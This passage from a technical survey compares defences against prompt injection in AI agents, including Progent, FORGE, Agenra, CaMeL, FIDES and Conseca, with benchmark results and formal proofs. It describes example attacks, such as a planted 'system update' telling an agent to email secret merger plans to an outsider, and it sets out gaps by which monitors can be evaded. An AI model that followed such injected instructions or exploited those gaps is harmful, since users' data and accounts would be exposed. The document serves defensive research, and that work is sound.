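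Another team, Hempel and colleagues, reported less favourable results for Progent. In their comparison, which used GPT-4.1, 11.5% of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against it. The choice of model and configuration can evidently change the result substantially.

### The adaptive test of Progent

AgentDojo uses fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks had already defeated model-based checks that did well against fixed ones. In June 2026, researchers at LaunchSafe Research reported an adaptive test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

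The study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. It combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal. It left out the travel setting because the agent got stuck in very long loops. The whole study was run three times.

Their adaptive attack used a single template, which presented the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already authorised so that the policy-writing model would add a rule allowing it. That model was the natural target because wording has no effect on the rule engine.

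| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack, attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work, attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which suggests it was a weak attack. The researchers think its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, however, attack success rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. This increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3), although the researchers dismiss it as within one standard deviation. It is still weak evidence because there were so few tasks. The three runs repeated the same tasks at temperature zero, so the small deviations show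 only that the result is repeatable on those tasks.

In office work, where the agent mostly read and summarised, it ignored every injection even without a defence. Progent therefore had no attacks to stop, yet it reduced utility from 56.3% to 28.5%. Utility also fell in Slack, from 47.5% to 20.8%, but did not change in banking. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote each policy and considered updating it after tool calls. Shi and colleagues found no comparable loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the loss may be due to the weak model that wrote the policies, but the study didn't test the agent and policy-writer roles separately.

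The test covered one weak agent and one attack template. It did not include attacks optimised with the model's weights, or attacks that used only actions the policy already allowed, such as one that might change what Alice's assistant tells Ben in its reply. LaunchSafe builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it has an interest in a good result. The researchers do call their findings preliminary and note that they have not been peer-reviewed.

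Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on Progent's policy-writing model, run with GPT-4o, succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. A separate re-evaluation on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks found that Progent had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that Progent resists attempts to make its policy-writing model grant new permissions. They provide little evidence about how well it resists an attacker who optimises an attack around the actions it permits.

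### Rules about earlier events

Progent checks one call at a time. Its rules can't express "don't email outsiders after reading both a confidential file and a stranger's text", because an email's arguments don't include what the agent has read. FORGE, the monitor with Datalog rules, can enforce such a rule. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in February 2026 under the name PCAS.

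FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with arrows to each one from the events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, the engine follows the arrows backwards to find everything the action may depend on. A simple log would be misleading when several agents work at once, because it only lists events in order. If one agent reads a secret file just before another sends an email, the graph shows whether any information passed between them.

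Under the Datalog rule for dependence, event *x* depends on event *y* if an arrow leads from *y* to *x*, or if an arrow leads from *y* to some event that *x* depends on. The engine applies the rule repeatedly, so it covers chains of any length. The time to evaluate a fixed set of Datalog rules grows only polynomially with the number of recorded events.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule engine of this kind on an agent with access to secret merger plans. A file contained a fake system update that told the agent to email the plans to an outside "auditor". With only a warning in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. Under three versions of the rules, it never managed to send them in 15 trials, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time. Under one version, the agent read the plans and tried to email them eight times, and the engine blocked every attempt.

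When FORGE refuses a call, it can send the agent both what went wrong and what is missing. A developer attaches a suggestion to a rule, such as "register first", and the engine includes it in the refusal.

### Why full enforcement left compliance at 93%

The better-known result comes from six airline and retail customer service tasks that Palumbo and colleagues chose from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every task five times with the company's policy of about 2,000 words in the prompt, and five times with the policy left out of the prompt and the engine enforcing it.

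The agents passed 43 of 90 runs (48%) with the prompt and 84 of 90 (93%) with the engine. The benchmark's test also requires the agent to do the job correctly, so these pass rates measure more than policy compliance, which is what Palumbo and colleagues call them. No action that the engine allowed broke a coded rule, but a run could still fail because the engine can only refuse wrong actions and can't make the agent choose the right one.

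All six failures came from GPT-5.2. In three runs of an airline booking, it chose the wrong payment method or left out a passenger. In three runs of a return and exchange, it made a partial return too early or used the wrong item numbers. Such a mistake counts as a violation only if someone has written a rule against it. Using the wrong payment method broke a coded rule in the retail tasks but counted as a reasoning error in the airline booking.

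Palumbo and colleagues argue that enforcement did not cause these failures. This fits the results on the return task, which GPT-5.2 passed twice in five attempts under both conditions. It fits the booking task less well, because passes fell from four to two. Five attempts are too few to tell whether enforcement caused the drop, but the engine condition also removed the written policy from the prompt, which the agent may have needed as guidance. An operator could keep the policy in the prompt and enforce it as well.

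The tasks also favour the engine. Each was meant to provoke a particular kind of violation, and the researchers wrote rules against those violations, so a company shouldn't expect the same gain across all its work. One airline rule refuses a cancellation when the customer's reason isn't covered, and it gets the reason from a function that reads the conversation. The rule caught customers who changed their story, but it would have no basis for refusing a customer who gave a false reason that was covered from the start.

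### What a machine-checked engine adds

Even a small engine can behave unexpectedly when policies are combined. Progent lets an organisation set a fixed general policy that takes priority over the policy for each task. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination never allows a call that the general policy would refuse on its own. Their algorithm doesn't have this property, because the general policy alone refuses any call it has no rule for, but in the combination the task policy decides those calls and may allow them. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected a proof of the claim. The algorithm does guarantee the weaker property that a task policy can't override an explicit ban in the general policy.

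Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove four properties that hold for every policy in *Tether*'s language.

- Adding a rule that allows an action can't cancel another rule's denial.
- If a policy includes another as a requirement, no other rule can override the required policy's denials.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict.
- A refused action leaves the engine's security records unchanged.

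The last property matters because *Tether* keeps labels on files from one command to the next. If a refused command could change the labels, an attacker might use failed attempts to relabel a secret file as public. These properties are separate from those proved about a particular policy, such as the property that secret data never leaves the local machines.

The proofs don't cover *Tether*'s translation of system calls into actions, so Sistla and colleagues test it. Their software generates sequences of file operations with known correct labels, carries out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compares *Tether*'s labels and verdict with the expected ones. For example, it might copy a file with the ordinary copy command, a chain of programs, or a direct transfer inside the kernel. The tests can reveal methods that the translation handles wrongly, but they can't rule out others.

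### Quotas and approvals

*Agenra* applies machine-checked rules to tool calls and records more about them. In its main example, an agent must remove the private fields from a report and send the result to a colleague once. The policy requires the message body to come from the Sanitize function and the recipient to match the address in a designated directory, and it allows only one attempt to send. Both the user's permissions and a separate maximum set by the application must allow the call.

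The engine would block sending the raw report, because it is still marked confidential. It would also block sending public text that Sanitize did not produce, and any second attempt to send.

A failed first attempt still counts against the quota, because *Agenra* never restores it. If a mail server times out, for instance, the engine can't determine whether the message was sent, and restoring the quota could lead to a duplicate. However, this also means the engine blocks a legitimate retry.

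An application can also require approval for an exact call. The approval works once and covers only the stored values that the reviewer approved. If the agent edits the summary afterwards, the approval no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the agent runs Sanitize again and gets identical text, because the engine treats that text as a new value.

The agent must not be able to change these records, for example by resetting a counter or issuing an approval. The prototype keeps them in the same Python process as the code that handles calls, and Python doesn't isolate them from other code in that process. If an agent can run Python, the operator would therefore need to run the agent's code outside that process. The proofs also assume that the engine handles one call at a time.

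Quotas make it hard to change a policy safely, because widening one permission can block a legitimate task that the old policy allowed. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. *Agenra* counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can instead delete A a second time, which the old policy forbade.

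*Agenra* can certify that a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Its developers tested this on 51 changes they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe. Raising the quota in the report example to two preserves every old sequence, but it also allows a second message.

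| | *Agenra* | *Tether* |
|---|---|---|
| What the engine examines | A tool call and the stored values it uses | The effects of a shell command |
| What Lean proves | How the engine matches and charges permissions, where a named argument came from, which policy changes preserve old tasks | How rules combine, and chosen invariants of a particular policy |
| What remains trusted | The Python code around the engine, the descriptions of tools and sources, the tools' own behaviour | The tracing and translation of system calls, the sandbox, the network proxy, the kernel |
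| What it must remember | Quotas used, approvals spent, addresses found, the source and label of each value | Labels on files, the sensitivity of what the agent has read, the agent's privilege level |

Both also rely on Lean's compiler and runtime. Neither can supply a rule that the developer forgot. In *Agenra*'s report example, the rule about Sanitize checks only which function produced the message, so an attacker's text passes if the agent runs it through Sanitize first. Adding a rule that Sanitize's input must come from the report closes this gap, but all the proofs held without that rule.

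### What rule checking costs

As the timings for *NOMOS* showed, the comparison itself takes very little time. Most of the cost comes from extra work by the model.

In the customer-service tests, runs with the engine took about 20% longer on average, because agents had to retry after refusals. The increase was largest for Claude on the airline tasks, from 43.7 to 63.5 seconds. Token costs fell by 3.3% on average, since the prompt no longer contained the long policy. In the test with the merger plans, the average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 8.5 and 10.4 seconds, and the cost per trial rose by less than a fifth of a cent.

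These overheads are far below the 15-fold increase in model calls in the LaunchSafe test, mainly because Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules in advance. Progent uses extra model calls to fit a policy to each request. Fixed rules avoid those calls, but they have to work for every request the assistant might receive, so they usually allow more than any single request needs. A fixed policy for Alice's assistant might permit messages to all her contacts, although replying to Ben requires only one address.

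## Decisions based on where data came from

A contact list covers the people Alice already knows, but some requests involve an address that isn't on it yet. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send a tax form to her new bookkeeper, and the assistant proposes this call:

```
send_email(to="carol@ledger.example", attachment="tax_form.pdf")
```

If Alice typed the address, the call does what she wants, but if the assistant copied it from a stranger's email, the stranger may have chosen where the form goes. The call is identical in both cases, so a check that examines only the tool's name and arguments can't tell them apart. The check also needs provenance labels, which record where each value came from.

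### How labels combine

An *integrity label* records whether an untrusted person could have influenced a value. In its simplest form, it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". A *confidentiality label* records who may read the value, and can be a set of permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) formalizes both.

A value derived from several others gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects all of them. If *i* is the integrity label and *R* the set of readers, then

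(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (trusted only if both are trusted, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

For example, Alice's account number might have the label (trusted, {Alice}), and an email from the attacker might have the label (untrusted, {Alice, attacker}). A text based on both is untrusted, and only Alice may read it.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used for an answer. A cautious system therefore gives the answer the join of the labels on everything in the context, so one email from a stranger makes all later output untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from only those messages.

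### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba proposed a rule for integrity labels in the 1970s, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* applies it to agents. When a model reads untrusted data, its integrity level drops, and an agent at the lower level may not authorise a high-integrity action such as a payment. This keeps the untrusted data from influencing the action.

The rule doesn't depend on what the text says. A harmless newsletter lowers the agent's level as much as an attack does, so the system doesn't have to recognise the attack.

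Costa and colleagues turn the two kinds of label into two policies:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call may send data to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people allowed to read that data.

Sending data out safely requires both the confidentiality policy and the integrity policy. An injection could still trigger a call under the confidentiality policy alone, although the policy would limit what the call could disclose. The integrity policy alone would let the assistant reveal a secret, but only if trusted input led it to.

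These policies block much legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent, in which one model reads everything and chooses every tool call. Such an agent completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks without the checks and 20.0% with them. Most attempts to reduce this loss keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### The dual-LLM pattern

The simplest way to do this is to choose all the tool calls before reading anything untrusted. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises a paper that calls this *plan-then-execute*. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the message, but it couldn't change the recipient.

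Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, had proposed a related design, the *dual-LLM pattern*, in April 2023.

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools. It never receives text from emails, web pages or other untrusted sources.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.
3. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$summary1` and gives the privileged model only the name.
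4. The privileged model asks the software to show `$summary1` to the user, and the software fills in the text.

When Alice asks for a summary of the attacker's email, the instruction to fetch a page reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call Fetch. The attacker can still make the summary false or put a harmful link in it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the pattern, which Willison (2025) concedes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The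 assistant then follows the plan unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

DeepMind's *CaMeL* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps the two models. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL labels every value in the program. These labels, called *capabilities*, record the value's sources and permitted readers.

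Suppose Alice writes, "Find Ben's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting." The last email is from an attacker and claims that Ben has a new address. The privileged model has only Alice's request to work from, and writes something like this:

```
email   = read_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Ben's address?", email, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
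```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program.

1. It calls the mail tool and stores the message in `email`, labelled as coming from an outside sender.
2. It passes the message to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The model returns the attacker's.
3. It labels `address` as derived from `email`, and therefore untrusted. The body is trusted because the privileged model wrote it from Alice's request alone.
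4. Before calling `send_email`, it runs the policy for that tool, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

The policy here requires a trusted recipient. If Alice's settings already list the address as trusted, the interpreter can send the message without asking her. The attacker's address is unknown, so CaMeL must refuse the call or ask Alice. Although the attacker successfully manipulated the quarantined model, the label still recorded where the address came from.

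Confidentiality labels protect the account number in a similar way. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to answer a stranger's question using her private notes, which contain the number. The quarantined model reads both, and an injected instruction makes it put the number in its answer. Only Alice may read the notes, so only she may read the answer, and the policy blocks the assistant from sending it to the stranger.

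The policy also refuses an honest answer such as "Thursday suits me", because that answer came from the notes too. Dongol proves, for a simplified model of CaMeL, that without labels the quarantined model can quote the notes in an answer that the plan then sends. The proof also shows that with labels the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, provided the attacker cannot observe refused requests, but only because the agent sends no reply.

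Labels on data can also miss information revealed by which branch a program takes. If the program sends "1" when the quarantined model answers yes and "0" otherwise, each digit is a public constant and passes the check, but it reveals the answer. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also labeling values with the conditions they depend on, but Dongol leaves analysis of this mode to future work.

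### CaMeL's results and a later extension

With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, which reports these figures, also reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the completion rate as 67%, perhaps from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

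The loss is not always seven points. In Hempel and colleagues' comparison, which used GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, and some models are probably much better at this than others.

The quarantined model can be smaller because its task is easier than the privileged model's. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own computer, so the company serving the privileged model would never receive the contents of the user's mail. Delay is a bigger concern. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, estimate that a task that requires the quarantined model to read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary parsers.

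CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so a program can do most of its work before its last step fails. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check on the whole program before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a *finite-state machine*, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It marks each point with the tools called so far and the provenance of their arguments. Another program, a *model checker*, then searches every path for a violation of rules such as

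always (a call to `send_money` ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted)

In Alice's case, this check could reject the reminder program before the assistant opened her mail. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model gets a description of that path and can try to repair the program.

The method has the whole program in advance, so it can also check some rules that no stop-only monitor can enforce, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT's map treats the number of times a loop runs as unknown, so the method rejects some safe programs. CaMeL still checks at run time the rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file.

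### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' *FIDES* uses the same kinds of label but doesn't require a complete program at the start. Its planner is a language model that chooses one call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and FIDES controls what enters the planner's context.

1. Alice's request enters the context with the label "trusted".
2. The planner calls the mail tool, which returns emails with a label on each field.
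3. FIDES compares each field's label with that of the context. It leaves trusted fields visible and moves untrusted ones into variables, so the planner might receive an email's date and the name `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text.
4. The planner can pass a variable to another tool unread. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the joined label.
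5. The planner can inspect a variable as well. The contents then enter its context, and the context takes on their label.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

A policy can set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. For a message, it can require that the planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, but allow untrusted text in the body. Alice can then ask for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the planner sends the variable containing it without reading the text. An attacker can corrupt the summary but can't change who receives it.

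Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the text. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to check her latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and label it with that type. The operator's policy may then let the planner act on the answer, even though it came from untrusted text. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

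This is a deliberate exception to Biba's rule. A single yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction, but the attacker can still use it to decide whether Alice gets the event. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so a policy that accepts many of them gives an attacker much more influence than a policy that accepts only one.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against an AgentDojo attack that names the agent's tools. They corrected the scores by hand because the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the call or permitted a harmless message. After correction, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When they kept the variables but switched off the policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could inspect an untrusted variable and then follow the instructions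 in it.

The set-up nearly guaranteed the result of zero. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use. The test confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but the utility results are more informative.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
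|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policy. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for an ordinary agent without protection. Variables helped in every setting except travel, because the policy lets many travel tools run after untrusted reads and the planner often handled variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

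Most of the remaining failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the context's integrity, so FIDES blocks the payment.

### Who assigns the first label

The join keeps labels consistent, but it can't correct a label that was wrong at the source. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so if Alice pastes in a prompt that an attacker sent her, the attacker's words get her label. The same would have happened in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Tallam and Miller propose screening the initial prompt for suspicious phrases, which would reintroduce a check that can make mistakes. They also suggest a separate tag for files that users upload, which a policy can test exactly.

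Tools also have to label their results. For example, a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, so the address can sometimes be trusted when the message body cannot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that in the deployed form of FIDES, a value that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

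### Relative security

Correct labels don't determine what an agent should be allowed to reveal. The strictest standard, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. If Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference each time it follows her instruction.

Dongol proposes a standard, *relative security*, that allows intended disclosures without requiring a list of them. It compares the real agent with a *reference agent* that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but with a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

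Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's secrets. An agent *leaks* this pair if it has two runs, one with each value, in which the attacker sends the same emails but observes different results. Relative security requires that whenever the real agent leaks a pair, the reference agent also leaks it from the same starting memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may have to send the reference agent a different email to get the information.

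Suppose the attacker writes "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys. Alice never authorised this reply, but it satisfies relative security because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant includes it, the reply violates relative security, because no email would have got the code from the reference agent.

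The standard covers only what an injection adds to an attacker's knowledge. An agent can therefore meet it even if an injection makes the agent delete Alice's mail, because the deletion leaks nothing. An injection can also increase the amount of information leaked without violating the standard. Suppose the plan lets a correspondent guess a secret and has the agent reply "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still passes, because for any two secrets, some guess would already have told them apart. Dongol defines a stronger *uniform* version that rules out this case.

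Removing a tool can even turn a pass into a failure. If the plan sends the attacker a secret by design, an injection that fetches a web address containing the same secret discloses nothing new, so the result is a pass. Once the operator revokes Send, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret but the injected fetch still does, so the result is a failure.

### The fence theorem

A *fence* is a monitor that revokes tools once the agent reads untrusted content. It applies Biba's rule to the whole context at once, and Dongol treats it as a version of FIDES's rule for consequential actions. The fence theorem says that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

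- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and trusted software runs it.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No later input restores any of those tools.
- Each injection is a single call. Its arguments may contain any of the user's secrets.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so neither the secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when it obeys.
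- The run ends. For a run that may continue forever, the model must also be unable to go on obeying injections without end.

The theorem concerns an attacker who sees the contents and order of the calls they receive, and it compares only runs in which the same number of calls arrive between consecutive reads. It assumes that the attacker can't observe timing or refusals, and that every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor. It also assumes that tools don't return data the attacker chooses in response to a call, which rules out a search engine that the attacker runs.

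The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected text to obey, so the agents behave identically. After that read, the monitor denies each injected call without changing its own state, while the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the plan's next step and get the same answer from the monitor. The attacker therefore observes the same thing from both agents, which also proves the uniform version.

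The single-call condition excludes an injected program that changes the assistant's memory. Without calling a revoked tool, such a program could overwrite a variable that the plan later sends. A sandbox that discards the program's changes restores the guarantee.

An assistant that handles a series of emails must also eventually regain its tools. If Alice's next request restores Send while the previous email is still in the context, an injection in that email could still trigger Send. Dongol's *session fence* restores tools only when a fresh session begins and clears everything the model retained from untrusted content, including anything outside the visible context.

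### Early, middle and late fences

In another version, the plan itself contains a step, called a lock, that revokes Send for the rest of the run. The lock's position in the plan matters. In the table, "secret" means private data that the plan reads during the task.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected Send could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret |
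| Middle | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in the assistant's memory |
| Early | Lock, read the email | Nothing, if each injection is a single call |

At the middle fence, the assistant locks Send too late, even though it hasn't yet read the secret. The model can follow instructions in the email as soon as it reads them, and the assistant may still have Alice's account number in memory from an earlier session. The assistant therefore has to lock Send before it first reads untrusted data, even when the sensitive part of the task comes much later.

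An early fence also prevents the plan from sending anything after the read. An *approval*, a trusted input that permits a later call, can allow a reply, subject to its own conditions.

### What the Isabelle proof covers

Dongol formalised the theory and all the case studies in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. The development has about 31,600 lines and includes verdicts on 25 small example agents. Some of the positive verdicts cover only the attack in the example, whereas the fence theorem covers a whole class of attacks.

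Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof, as Lean did for *Tether*. Dongol compared the paper's definitions and theorems with the formal versions by hand. Nobody has proved that CaMeL, FIDES or any other deployed system satisfies them. The work also does not cover multi-agent systems, tools with malicious descriptions, or planners that misunderstand the user.

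### Tasks that untrusted content has to direct

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contains. Summarising three emails and sending the result is data-independent if the summary stays in a variable. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the planner has to read the list before it can know which tools it needs.

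By one count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. CaMeL's programs can contain branches, and FIDES can have the quarantined model choose from a short list such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email". Both methods work when someone can list the possible actions beforehand. An attacker can still pick from the list, so every option has to be acceptable.

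Coding agents are harder to fit into this scheme because they often need documentation that strangers wrote. The paper on design patterns suggests that a quarantined model convert such documentation into a strict description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would lose the explanations and examples. Willison doubts that even this is safe, since a function name could itself be an instruction to delete files for compliance.

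The policy also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume such tools, which a browser agent that works by clicking doesn't have.

Dongol's theorem doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read and so no reference agent to compare them with. FIDES can run such an agent, but once its planner inspects an untrusted document in full, the policy refuses every call that requires a trusted context. If Alice wants her assistant to follow instructions in a file that a stranger could have edited, the label can only mark the instructions as untrusted, and someone still has to decide whether to accept them.

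## Who writes the policy and who approves exceptions

An enforcement point applies whatever policy it holds. If the policy lets Alice's assistant email anyone, even a flawless check will let every message through, including the attacker's. A fixed check removes uncertainty from the decision, but uncertainty can return through the person or model that writes the rules, or through whoever grants exceptions.

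### Permissions that depend on the request

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. For an agent, the only guide to the permissions it needs is the user's latest request. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read it but not write to it.

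Nobody could have written either policy before hearing the request. Adding the second set of permissions to the first would be unsafe, because the agent could still comment while reading text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and predicting a new policy for each request. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the operator needs a safe way to change the policy while untrusted text is present. For this, they suggest policy languages that let software calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total privileges, much as Progent's solver compares an old policy with a new one.

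### What each author lets an attacker influence

An administrator's fixed rules have to cover every request, so for GitLab they would probably allow comments throughout a project. A model that writes rules for each request can limit comments to one issue, such as issue 745. A model that also revises the rules during the task can add a related issue that the agent discovers, but an attacker may have written the text that led the agent to it.

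| Who writes the rules | What the author reads | What an attacker can influence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator, in advance | Expected tasks and tool descriptions | Records that the rules consult, such as a contact list | Allows more than one task needs, or blocks an unusual task |
| A model, at the start of a task | The request and selected trusted information | Anything wrongly marked as trusted, including a prompt that the user pasted | Omits a step that becomes necessary later |
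| A model, throughout the task | The above and results from tools | The apparent reasons for adding a permission | Adds a harmful permission or fails to add a useful one |

Operators can combine these arrangements, as when Progent lets an organisation's explicit bans override the policy that a model writes.

### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system from Google that writes a policy for each request. A separate language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any information the developer has marked as trusted. It writes conditions on each tool's arguments and explains them in English. Ordinary code then checks every action against those conditions. The policy-writing model never reads untrusted emails, although the agent can. The agent could therefore keep its context between the two GitLab requests while the other model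 wrote a new policy.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to reply to any urgent work emails. The generated policy bans deletion and allows messages from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent".

The explanation attached to this policy limits recipients to the listed users at work, but the rule itself accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including `eve@work.com.example.net`. This gap is harmless in the prototype, which delivers mail only between folders on one computer, but on the internet it could let a reply reach a stranger. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanations match the rules. Developers can also ask the user to approve the policy before the task starts.

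The rules also depend on which information the developer chooses to trust. The prototype trusts file names and email addresses, which help the model write narrower rules. But either can contain an instruction, and a stranger may have named a file that Alice saved from an email.

On 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion and none under one that banned every change. The security test used a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

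That exception illustrates a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager requests in an email, a model that can't read the email can't determine which actions to permit. It has to either allow a broad range of actions or refuse some that she wants.

### Wrong permissions in open-ended tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which some necessary actions become clear only during the task, such as when a checkout page tells the agent to log in first. The paper counts only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, a narrower count than the one given earlier for data-dependent tasks.

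Tool Filter selects the permitted tools at the start. DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a second model can approve departures from it. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
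| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

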